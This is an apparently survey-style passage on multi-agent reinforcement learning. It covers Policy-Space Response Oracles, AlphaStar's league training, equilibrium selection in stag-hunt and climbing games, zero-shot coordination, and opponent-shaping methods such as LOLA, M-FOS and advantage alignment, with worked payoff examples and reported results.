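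Another option is to train against the least exploitable mixture of stored policies, such as the one-third rock mixture above. Finding it requires testing mixtures against opponents from outside the stored set. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why that extra information matters. For any rule that uses only the stored payoffs, and any number N, the paper constructs a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to store all N. Some of these games have 100 strategies and an equilibrium that mixes only three. A rule with access to the full game could solve them in five rounds, but that access isn't available in a large game.

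The practical method trains several candidate policies against different mixtures. For each one, it estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if that candidate were added, then keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. With the same amount of simulated play, it got closer to equilibrium than earlier versions of PSRO in tests on two-player zero-sum games.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the weighting rule's code, kept versions that lowered exploitability, and then simplified the result by hand. The simplified rule compares each stored policy's payoff with the average, adds up these differences over many rounds of the small game, and plays policies in proportion to their positive totals. Its final output is the average of the mixtures it played. On 18 small games,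 some with three or four players, it always ranked in the top three against standard rules such as Nash and uniform weights. All the best responses were exact, so the experiment didn't test how well the rule works with the errors of reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding diversity

A new policy adds little if it duplicates an old one. In rock-paper-scissors, a second scissors policy makes the payoff table larger without adding a new way to play. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) distinguishes policies that act differently from policies that get different results against the stored opponents. Training can add a bonus to the usual reward for either kind of difference.

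Balduzzi and colleagues encourage specialists without a separate bonus. For each policy in the Nash mixture, they train a successor only against opponents that the policy already beats or ties with, so the successor builds on the policy's strengths and ignores its weaknesses. They tested this method on two games about dividing limited resources among several contests, where cycles are common. It did better than training against the whole Nash mixture, and both did far better than self-play. But training against a uniform mixture did about as well as training against the Nash mixture, so keeping old opponents may account for much of the benefit over self-play.

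Difference alone is not the goal, since a new policy can differ from the stored ones and still play badly. In later work described in the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, Yao and others found that several diversity measures had no clear connection to how close the stored set was to an equilibrium. They proposed rewarding policies that extend the range of behaviour the stored policies can produce when mixed.

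### When to stop

PSRO can in principle stop when no new policy earns more than the current mixture. Training may fail to find a better policy even when one exists, so researchers usually stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the measured gain falls below a threshold. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) notes that existing methods often need more than 100 rounds in Leduc poker, a game with only six cards.

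Comparing versions of PSRO by the exploitability of their own mixtures may make one look worse only because it weights a good set of policies badly. It is fairer to compare the least exploitable mixture that each version could form from its policies, and the exploitability of that mixture can't increase as the set grows.

### The league behind AlphaStar

The best-known relative of PSRO is the league that trained AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in 2019. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious play had not produced strong agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore gave agents different jobs:

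- **Main agents** trained against themselves and all past players in the league, meeting the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
- **Main exploiters** trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** trained against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The exploiters resemble the challenger that beat Littman's football policy, but the main agents could learn from losing to them. The league trained 12 agents, each on 32 specialised chips for 44 days, and accumulated almost 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server.

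Smaller experiments measured the effects of individual parts of the training. Agents trained by self-play alone reached a rating of 1519, almost as high as the 1540 of main agents trained in the usual way. But they won an average of only 46% of games against their most difficult past version, compared with about 70% for agents that kept training against old players. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1824. The league also depended on human games, and an agent trained without them reached a rating of only 149. Vinyals and colleagues caution that their matches against people were anonymous, so they did not directly test whether a repeat opponent could learn to exploit AlphaStar.

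### The cost of the table and the responses

With n roles and k stored policies per role, the payoff table has kⁿ entries, and each entry takes many simulated episodes to estimate. Ten policies per role give 100 entries for two roles and 10 billion for ten roles. Even with five roles, adding an eleventh policy to each creates 61,051 new entries.

Structure in the game can reduce this. If ten vehicles are interchangeable, only the number using each policy matters, which leaves 92,378 combinations. If each vehicle's payoff is a sum of separate interactions with the others, one table per pair is enough, with 4,500 entries in total. In their survey, Bighashdel and colleagues suggest the pairwise form as a research direction. Lanctot and colleagues avoided the table by training a fixed number of levels in parallel and estimating the weights from play. Memory then grows only in proportion to n²k²,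 but the agents train against slightly outdated copies of one another.

PSRO also trains a separate best response for every role in every round. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) replaces these separate runs with a single shared dataset. All agents play their current mixtures, and each agent then learns a response from the same recorded episodes. If the shared dataset has as many episodes as one separate run, this divides the simulated play needed to train responses by the number of roles, but it doesn't reduce the play needed to fill in the payoff table.

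The recordings are limited to what the current mixtures do, so if vehicle A always waits at the bridge, the data contain nothing about what happens when it goes. In Kuhn poker, which is small enough for the data to cover every situation, the shared dataset worked almost as well as standard PSRO. In the larger Leduc poker, exploitability leveled off clearly higher than with standard PSRO.

The best remedy was to collect data with each agent following, with probability δ, the response it was currently learning. With δ = 0.5, this came close to the accuracy of standard PSRO in Leduc poker after 100 rounds, using 1 million training episodes instead of 2 million. Bighashdel and colleagues plot the remaining loss of accuracy and describe it as small. Running separate training every tenth round removed most of that loss but required about 100,000 more episodes.

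The theoretical guarantee is less helpful. If every response is within ε of the best one against the altered mixtures, no player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by switching strategies at the end, where R is the range of possible payoffs. At δ = 0.5, this limit is ε + R, but no player could gain more than R anyway. In three simulated games of movement and pursuit, the method reached similar exploitability to PSRO. Every test had two players or two opposing teams, so the experiments demonstrate at most a twofold saving.

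### Many agents with partly shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy guarantees a player the value of the game, so finding one equilibrium is enough. That isn't true when the players' interests partly agree. If PSRO starts the bridge example with vehicle A always going and vehicle B always waiting, both are already playing best responses, so the method stops in the first round with an exploitability of zero and never finds the equilibrium in which B goes first. If both start by waiting, each learns to go. The table then contains the whole game, and the weighting rule has to choose among its three equilibria.

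PSRO can also end in a bad outcome for everyone when the agents share interests. In the pallet game, the best response to a partner that acts at random is to wait or tidy. Once the mixture consists of robots that don't lift, no robot gains by lifting alone, so PSRO stops with a team reward of 0 instead of 8. Storing more partners doesn't help if every new one is a best response to partners that don't lift.

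Some variants change the goal. Joint PSRO, which Marris and others proposed in 2021, uses correlated equilibria, so at the bridge it could find the fair traffic light. Researchers have also changed what new policies maximise, for example by including other agents' payoffs, which can move the stored set towards better outcomes for the group. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) tests, on general-sum card and bargaining games, a version that preserves the order of moves.

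PSRO is hard to recommend as a complete solution for large groups of vehicles or robots because of the size of the table and the choice among equilibria. It is more promising as a source of varied training partners. In simulated laser tag, independent learners lost 34% to 72% of their reward with unfamiliar partners. The parallel version of PSRO by Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss to between 5.5% and 15%. But that experiment had only two agents, and the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues lists scaling to more players as an open problem.

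## Which equilibrium learning agents reach

PSRO can stop at an equilibrium where the robots never lift the pallet, and measuring exploitability doesn't reveal this failure. Groups trained separately can also each reach a good equilibrium but fail when they have to work together. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run may settle on the first symbol and another on the second. Agents score perfectly within their own run but score 0 when paired with an agent from the other, and the average score across runs doesn't show this.

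### Three criteria in a stag hunt

Two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. If both choose Stag, each earns 4. A hunter who chooses Hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who chooses Stag alone earns nothing.

| | B plays Stag | B plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A plays Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Joint Stag and joint Hare are both Nash equilibria. If the partner plays Stag with probability p, Stag earns 4p on average, so it pays only if p is above 3/4. Game theorists use several criteria to choose between such equilibria, and the first two below come from Harsanyi and Selten's theory of 1988:

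- **Payoff dominance** favours an equilibrium that pays every agent more than the other one does. Here that is joint Stag.
- **Risk dominance** compares what each agent would lose by leaving each equilibrium alone, and multiplies the two agents' losses. Leaving joint Stag costs each agent 1 and leaving joint Hare costs each 3, so Hare wins by 9 to 1.
- **Maximin** favours the action with the best worst case. Hare guarantees 3 and Stag guarantees 0.

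Ordinary learning tends towards Hare. An untrained agent plays each action about half the time, so Stag is worth an average of 2 to its partner. The partner shifts towards Hare, which makes Stag even less attractive to the first agent. If both agents follow exact policy gradients in very small steps, they reach joint Stag only when their initial probabilities of playing Stag add up to more than 1.5, which is true of one eighth of all starting points.

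Maximising a potential doesn't help either, because the stag hunt's exact potential is highest at joint Hare. It is 0 there, −2 for joint Stag and −3 for the mismatches.

### Rare mistakes in a large population

Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, explained in 1993 why the risk-dominant outcome should also prevail in the long run. In such models, members of a population meet at random and play the game. Now and then one member reconsiders its action and chooses the best response to the population's current behaviour, but with a small probability ε it makes a mistake instead. An outcome is stochastically stable if, as ε shrinks to zero, the share of time the population spends there does not also shrink to zero.

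In a population of 20 where everyone plays Hare, 15 members must switch by mistake before Stag is as good as Hare, while only 5 mistakes are needed to make Hare as good when everyone plays Stag. The long-run odds of finding the population at Hare rather than Stag therefore grow roughly as (1/ε)¹⁰.

The long run may be very long, though. With ε at 1%, five mistakes in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, and a population of 2,000 would need 500 mistakes to leave Stag. A robot fleet that starts by coordinating on the better outcome could keep doing so for its whole service life.

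### Risk-seeking agents

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, keep this kind of model but change how agents evaluate an uncertain payoff R. Instead of its average, agents use

(1/β) log E[ e^(βR) ]

At β = 0 this is the ordinary average. A positive β gives more weight to high payoffs, which makes an agent risk-seeking, and a negative β gives more weight to low ones. Hare is always worth 3, while Stag is worth (1/β) log(p e^(4β) + 1 − p). The two are equal when

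p = (e^(3β) − 1) / (e^(4β) − 1)

| β | Stag pays if the partner plays it with probability above | Outcome selected in a large population |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.97 | Hare |
| 0 | 0.75 | Hare |
| 0.61 | 0.50 | Switching point |
| 1 | 0.36 | Stag |

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the selected outcome changes when this threshold crosses one half. They also analyse a version in which agents are less likely to make mistakes that lose more payoff. The change then comes at a β of about 0.90. The effect has the same direction in both versions, but the switching point depends on how agents make mistakes. If one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, large populations select it at every β.

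Risk-seeking lowers an agent's payoff when the other agents aren't risk-seeking too. An agent with β = 1 would play Stag with a partner that plays it 40% of the time, and would average 1.6 instead of 3.

Risk-seeking can be dangerous at the one-lane bridge. A risk-neutral vehicle goes if the other goes in fewer than 21% of meetings, but the same formula with β = 1 raises that limit to 88%. A risk-neutral partner would learn to give way to such a risk-seeking vehicle. Two risk-seeking vehicles have an equilibrium in which each randomly chooses to go 88% of the time, so they crash in 77% of their meetings.

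### A stag hunt on a grid

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, tested agents with different levels of caution in a stag hunt. Two agents move around a nine-by-nine grid, and each picks up a stag or a hare before they meet. The hares are close to where the agents start, and the stags are in the corners. An agent with a hare always gets 2, while an agent with a stag gets 4 if the other agent also has a stag and 0 otherwise.

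The paper calls Hare the risk-dominant outcome, but the standard test for risk dominance gives a tie, because an agent loses 2 by deviating alone from either equilibrium. Hare is the maximin choice. The paper also describes its risk parameter in opposite ways in the theory and the experiments, so the outcomes are easier to interpret than the parameter values.

The most cautious agents settled on Hare, with team returns near 20, and the least cautious settled on Stag, with returns near 60. Gonzales and colleagues then sometimes replaced one partner's action with a fixed one, such as a move in the same direction each time. Hare teams kept most of their return at every level of this disturbance, while Stag teams' returns fell sharply.

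These results are percentages of each team's own undisturbed return. A Stag team could lose two thirds of its return and still match an undisturbed Hare team, so the percentages alone don't show that Hare is the better choice with an unreliable partner. The experiment also used only one random seed.

The case for caution is stronger in the paper's other test, a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare soup. Without disturbance, cautious and risk-neutral agents did about equally well. When a fixed action replaced 30% of the partner's actions, moderately cautious agents kept 60% to 80% of their return, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%.

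### Optimism in the climbing game

The three-action game in which Claus and Boutilier's learners missed the best outcome is called the climbing game. Both agents receive the number shown.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

When its partner acts at random, each agent gets the highest average payoff from C, so both start with C and receive 5. They then change actions one at a time, which raises the payoff to 6 and then to 7. If Agent 2 plays only A and B, Agent 1 should choose A only when Agent 2 plays A more than 77% of the time.

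Optimistic learners give less weight to bad results, treating them as a sign that the partner was exploring. Hysteretic Q-learning, for example, uses a smaller learning rate when lowering an estimate than when raising it. Suppose a stag hunter's downward learning rate is a tenth of its upward one, and its partner plays Stag half the time. Its estimate for Stag then settles around 3.64 instead of 2, which is higher than the value of Hare. With these learning rates, Stag has the higher estimate whenever the partner plays it more than 23% of the time.

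*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this approach a mathematical basis. Its agents value the current joint policy as if the team could shift to a better one, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. With a standard penalty, this value equals the risk-seeking formula above with positive β. On cooperative tasks, these agents coordinated more reliably than risk-neutral learners and earlier optimistic learners.

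They assume that all agents receive identical rewards, and the version in which agents learn separately also assumes an environment without randomness. The second assumption matters because an agent that sees only its own rewards may be unable to tell whether a high reward came from a helpful partner or from luck. Garrido-Merchán suggests treating optimistic methods as ways to select an equilibrium rather than as improvements in learning.

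Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take optimism further. Their method trains each agent as if its teammates will always respond in the best possible way, so the value of action aᵢ in state s is

max over a₋ᵢ of Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

For Agent 1 in the climbing game, A is then worth 11, B is worth 7 and C is worth 6, so it learns to play A. The method uses centralised training with decentralised execution.

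The method found a best equilibrium in the climbing game with two and three agents, and in a related "penalty game". None of the seven existing methods it was compared with did so in all three games. In a food-gathering task with three agents and a penalty of 0.6 for a failed attempt, its return came close to the maximum of 1, while MAPPO's was about 0.6. In a task where two agents had to push a boulder together, its returns were negative for the first half of training because the agents kept trying joint actions that had failed. Repeated failures may be acceptable in a simulator but not with real vehicles.

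The assumption about teammates is reasonable only in what Christianos and colleagues call no-conflict games, where the same joint policies are best for everyone. At the bridge, each vehicle would act as if the other would wait, so both would go. The maximisation also runs over every combination of the teammates' actions, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of teammates. A version that reduces this computation with a coordination graph missed the best outcome in the three-agent climbing game, probably because it models agents only in pairs.

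Even when agents' interests don't conflict, they can fail to coordinate if more than one outcome is best. The penalty game has two outcomes worth 10, and agents that aim for different ones lose 100. Friend-Q, an older method that makes the same optimistic assumption as Pareto actor-critic, sometimes made this mistake. Pareto actor-critic avoided it in the experiments, although it isn't clear why, since its objective gives the two actions the same value. The agents could solve the problem by using a shared random bit to choose between the two outcomes.

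### Tracing an equilibrium from random play

Another approach starts from random play and gradually makes the agents more rational. In a quantal response equilibrium, every agent responds to the others using the smoothed rule of entropy regularisation, in which a temperature τ sets how often agents take worse options. At infinite temperature, everyone plays at random. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to follow this equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero. In almost every game, the path leads to a single Nash equilibrium.

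In the stag hunt, the probability of playing Stag starts at 50% and falls as τ decreases, to 44% at τ = 5, 28% at τ = 2 and 6% at τ = 1. The path ends with every player choosing Hare. Liu and colleagues note that methods of this kind select the risk-dominant equilibrium in some general settings.

The result can depend on how the designer lists the actions. At the pallet, Wait and Tidy have identical payoffs. With all three actions, each robot starts by lifting a third of the time, below the 40% that makes lifting worthwhile, and the path ends with neither robot lifting. If the designer deletes Tidy, each robot starts by lifting half the time and the path ends with both lifting. A vehicle with ten braking levels and a single action for holding speed could have a similar bias towards braking. To rate language models fairly, Liu and colleagues developed a measure of randomness that counts duplicate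 actions as one.

A method that selects a unique equilibrium may still select a poor one. The two vehicles are in identical positions at the bridge, so if the tracing procedure treats them alike, it ends at the randomising equilibrium, where each gets a payoff of about 0.21. Shared signals make correlated equilibria possible too, and Liu and colleagues explain that it is easy to define a rule that selects a unique one, for instance the most random. At the bridge, the most random correlated equilibrium leads to a crash in about 9% of meetings and gives each vehicle a payoff of 0.41, compared with 2 under a fair traffic light.

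### Partners who never trained together

Agents from different developers may have no chance to agree on a convention. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method that developers can apply separately to produce agents that work together at their first meeting.

Researchers often study coordination with unfamiliar partners using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a convention agents might learn, in which the hint "blue" means that the partner should play its leftmost card. Teammates who had learned the convention would understand the hint, but it would confuse a new partner.

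Other-play, which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced, discourages arbitrary conventions like this one. During training, it relabels the partner's policy using a randomly chosen symmetry φ of the game, such as a swap of two colours in Hanabi. The agents maximise the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over these symmetries, where J is the team's return. A convention about blue fails in this kind of training because the partner may be treating red as blue.

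Suppose two robots must choose the same loading dock to get a reward. Five identical docks give a reward of 10, and a sixth, painted yellow, gives 9. Self-play leads each team to settle on one of the five, so robots from different teams match only a fifth of the time and average 2. Other-play leads every robot to choose the yellow dock, which lowers the reward between teammates from 10 to 9 but raises the average between robots from different teams from 2 to 9.

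The original version needs someone to specify the symmetries in advance. It also can't help when no option stands out as the yellow dock does. On a perfectly symmetrical road, for example, it gives no reason to drive on the right rather than the left.

Other-play reduces the problem in Hanabi but doesn't remove it. In the three-player game, which has a maximum score of 25, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 with their own team, 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 with bots that imitated human players. The paper's method starts from agents that use no conventions. Its agents had a much smaller gap between their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners, and they scored higher with the human-like bots.

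Most of these tests pair agents from repeated runs of the same program, which may be easier than pairing agents from different developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this by writing 22 versions of other-play with different networks and training settings. They discarded 11 that performed poorly even with their own partners. In Yokai, another cooperative benchmark, the remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The small difference is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions, and another developer might use one of the discarded versions or a different method.

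Bandyopadhyay (2025) proves in *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence* that a newcomer to an established group may be unable to coordinate with the members, even if they are individually rational and reliably coordinate with one another. Watching the members interact helps, and the dissertation gives an upper bound on how much observation the newcomer needs.

### When efficiency, safety and fairness disagree

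*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) measures how often learners reach a target set of equilibria, and states that the target comes from an external criterion such as payoff dominance. In most systems the designer chooses the target less visibly, through the initial policies, the amount of exploration, the available actions and the agents' attitude to risk.

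Mohammadi and colleagues simulate a game in which two groups prefer different equilibria. If both groups choose their first action, group 1 gets 7 and group 2 gets 5. If both choose their second, they get 4 and 6. Three reasonable criteria lead to three different outcomes:

| Criterion | What the groups do | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | Both choose their first action | 7 | 5 | 12 |
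| Highest payoff for the worse-off group | A shared coin picks one of the two equilibria | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Best worst case for each group | Group 1 chooses its second action, group 2 its first | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The last outcome isn't an equilibrium, since group 1 could get 7 by switching. Payoff dominance doesn't favor either equilibrium here, because neither is better for both groups.

An engineer who knows how reliable an agent's partner is and how much harm a failure would do can sometimes resolve a conflict between efficiency and safety by calculating which action is better on average. In the original stag hunt, if the partner doesn't turn up with probability δ, Stag is worth 4(1 − δ) on average, so it is the better choice as long as δ is below 25%. If a lone stag hunter also suffered an injury worth −30, the limit would drop to about 3%.

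Fairness can't be settled this way, and the agents' owners have reasons to influence the result. When Mohammadi and colleagues made group 1 more risk-seeking, more of their simulations ended at the equilibrium that group 1 preferred. A car maker could similarly gain right of way by making its vehicles bolder, if its competitors didn't do the same. If they did, their vehicles could end up like the two risk-seeking ones at the bridge. It therefore seems better for a regulator or a common standard to set the criterion on a shared road than for each manufacturer to choose its own.

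## Learners that anticipate how others will learn

At the one-lane bridge, a bold vehicle can gain right of way because other vehicles learn to give way to it. Some learning algorithms are designed to exert this influence by predicting how other agents will learn. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a possible partner. They have studied it mostly in social dilemmas, where all the agents end up worse off if each does what is best for itself than if they had cooperated.

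### Sharing a resource that regrows

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated dilemma in which seven agents move around a map with six apple bushes. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Apples regrow faster when there are other apples nearby, and don't regrow if there are none.

Suppose an apple left on the bush leads to an average of three apples later, which the seven agents share equally. The group gets three apples instead of one, but the agent that left the apple gets only 3/7 of an apple. It would get more by eating the apple at once, but if all seven agents do this, the bushes die.

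The two-agent version is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two robots each harvest half of a grove, and fruit left in one half helps the other half regrow. A robot that leaves some fruit unpicked lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other robot's by 2.

| | B restrains | B strips |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A strips** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A robot gets 1 more reward by stripping, whatever the other does, so in a single round both strip. If they meet repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on the other's past actions. The best-known way is tit-for-tat, which starts with restraint and then copies the other's previous action. If both robots give enough weight to later rewards, mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium in which each gets a reward of 1 per round. It is also an equilibrium for both to strip every round, which gives each a reward of 0.

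A simple model shows why independent learners tend to reach the second equilibrium. Suppose A copies B's previous action with probability r and otherwise strips, while B restrains with probability y in every round. Over many rounds, A restrains a fraction ry of the time, so the average payoffs are

V_A = 2y − ry

V_B = 2ry − y

B gains from restraint only if r is above ½. But each unit increase in r lowers A's payoff by y, so A learns to repay less if it treats B's behaviour as fixed. Once r falls below ½, B learns to strip too, and both end up with 0. This happens even if A starts by repaying 80% of the time.

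Real learners don't always fail like this. Duque and colleagues mention later work in which Q-learners with optimistic starting estimates found a cooperative strategy.

### Differentiating through the other's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method known as LOLA. An ordinary policy-gradient agent improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return given both agents' current policy parameters. A LOLA agent improves its return after the other agent's next learning step:

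V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η is the other agent's step size. For a small step, this return is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Agent 1's own parameters affect Δθ₂, because they affect what agent 2 has an incentive to learn. Differentiating through that dependence gives the direction of the LOLA update:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

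The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. (LOLA leaves out one further term, which comes from the dependence of ∇₂V₁ on θ₁.)

The method needs to know a lot about the other agent: its rewards, its policy parameters, its learning rule and its step size.

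In a single round of the grove game, the extra term is zero. B gains 1 by stripping whatever A does, so A can't influence what B learns. In the repeated model, A can influence B through r, and the LOLA update changes r in proportion to

−y + 2η(2 − r)

If η is above ½, this is always positive, so r rises to 1. A then copies every action, B learns to restrain, and each earns 1. With η = 0.4, r settles at 0.75 once B always restrains. A then earns 1.25 and B earns 0.5, which is still better for B than stripping. Press and Dyson described strategies of this kind in 2012 and called them extortion. A LOLA agent can therefore reciprocate fully or extort, depending on how fast it assumes the other learns.

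Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of agents that remember only the previous round. They used payoffs 2 lower than those in the grove table, which makes no strategic difference, so the averages here have 2 added back. Pairs of independent learners averaged 0.02 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 and mostly played tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled play, the LOLA average fell to 0.83.

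LOLA also stops the interceptor and evader from spiraling outward. In that game, the extra term pulls the interceptor's deviation a back by 16ηa, and does the same for the evader's deviation. If η equals the agents' own step size, the update is identical to that of the extra-gradient method, which also converges.

LOLA's need to know the other agent's parameters is a bigger problem in larger games. Foerster and colleagues tested it in a grid game where two agents, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% were when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour.

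### Two shapers at the bridge

LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. At the bridge, let vehicles A and B go with probabilities p and q. A's ordinary gradient is 3 − 14q, and LOLA adds 14η(14p − 1). If p and q both start at 0.5 and η is 0.1, the ordinary gradient is −4 and the extra term is +8.4, for a total of +4.4. Each vehicle learns to go more often because it predicts that the other will learn to wait. Eventually both go every time and crash at every meeting.

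*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found the same failure in a harsher version of chicken, where each agent loses 100 in a crash. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. *COLA* (2022) describes such behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt. It also notes that LOLA can push agents away from a stable outcome they have already reached.

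### The other's learning as an environment

LOLA anticipates only the other agent's next learning step. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats the other agent's entire learning process as the environment of a larger game, in which each step is a whole episode of the original game. The state is both agents' current policies, the action is the policy to use in the next episode, and the reward is that episode's return. After each episode, the other agent learns in its usual way. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a long-term plan for influencing that agent, without derivatives or a model of its learning rule.

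In the simple grove model, a long-term planner would keep r just above ½, earning almost 1.5 per round and leaving the other robot with barely more than 0. M-FOS did about as well against an independent learner. The table shows average scores per round, with the first-named agent's score first and 2 added back to the prisoner's dilemma scores.

| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
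| Two independent learners | 0.02 each | 0.00 each |
| LOLA and an independent learner | 0.70, 0.48 | 0.94, −0.97 |
| Two LOLA agents | 0.91 each | −85.96 each |
| M-FOS and an independent learner | 1.49, −0.14 | 0.97, −1.03 |
| Two M-FOS agents | 0.99 each | −0.01 each |

The independent learner's −0.14 is worse than it could have got by always stripping. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until its co-player often showed restraint, then alternated between extortion and stripping. The independent learner adapted too slowly to protect itself.

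Lu and colleagues also report that M-FOS exploited LOLA when it used a genetic algorithm as its optimiser, but not when it used a standard policy-gradient method. In the second case, the two agents each averaged about 0.97.

Two M-FOS agents cooperated because Lu and colleagues trained each one first against only independent learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise describes M-FOS as commonly learning to exploit when it trains against independent learners and to reciprocate when it trains against itself. Whether M-FOS agents cooperate therefore depends at least as much on their training partners as on their ability to shape how others learn.

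### Advantage alignment

Duque and colleagues reduced shaping to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. An agent's advantage Aₜ is how much better things turned out at step t than it expected. Agent 1 replaces its own advantage with

A¹ₜ + βγ ( Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ ) A²ₜ

where the sum runs over earlier steps k and β sets the strength of the effect. If the interaction has gone well for agent 1 so far, actions that help agent 2 become more likely. If it has gone badly, they become less likely.

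If both robots in the grove have been restraining half the time and only immediate payoffs count, A's restraint has an advantage of −0.5 for A and +1 for B. With γ = 0.9 and β = 2, its adjusted advantage for A is +0.31 if both restrained in the previous round, and −2.93 if only A did. The result resembles tit-for-tat, which Duque and colleagues' agents learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

During training, the method needs the other agent's advantages, and therefore its rewards, but not its parameters. It also assumes that the other agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value to the agent.

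Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at every Nash equilibrium. This avoids one of LOLA's faults, but always stripping is also an equilibrium, so the term doesn't move agents away from it once they are there. Success must therefore depend partly on where learning starts and how the agents estimate advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) similarly attributes some of the method's success to a strong initial bias towards cooperation. In its simulation of companies facing climate risk, agents trained this way shared the cost of reducing the risk, while ordinary learners invested too much and didn't coordinate.

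### Cooperation from varied co-players

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) found, in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, that agents could learn to cooperate without any of these special updates. They trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the grove table. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a co-player with a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents didn't know which kind of co-player they had, so they had to work it out from the game so far.

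Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under both a standard actor-critic method and a new one that plans with a learned model of the game. Weis and colleagues ran two controls, one that trained agents only against other learners and one that kept the mixed pool but told each agent who its co-player was. Both ended in mutual defection, the equivalent of both robots stripping.

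The second control is the more informative one, because it shows that variety alone wasn't enough. Weis and colleagues' explanation builds on Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, and they tested it in stages:

1. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to adapt to its co-player within a single game, using its memory of earlier rounds.
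2. Weis and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts quickly is easy to steer.
3. Two extorting agents then trained together. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

An agent that already knows its co-player doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the co-player has no adaptation to exploit through extortion, and the process never starts.

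The third stage was less reliable with the standard actor-critic method. Some pairs moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed.

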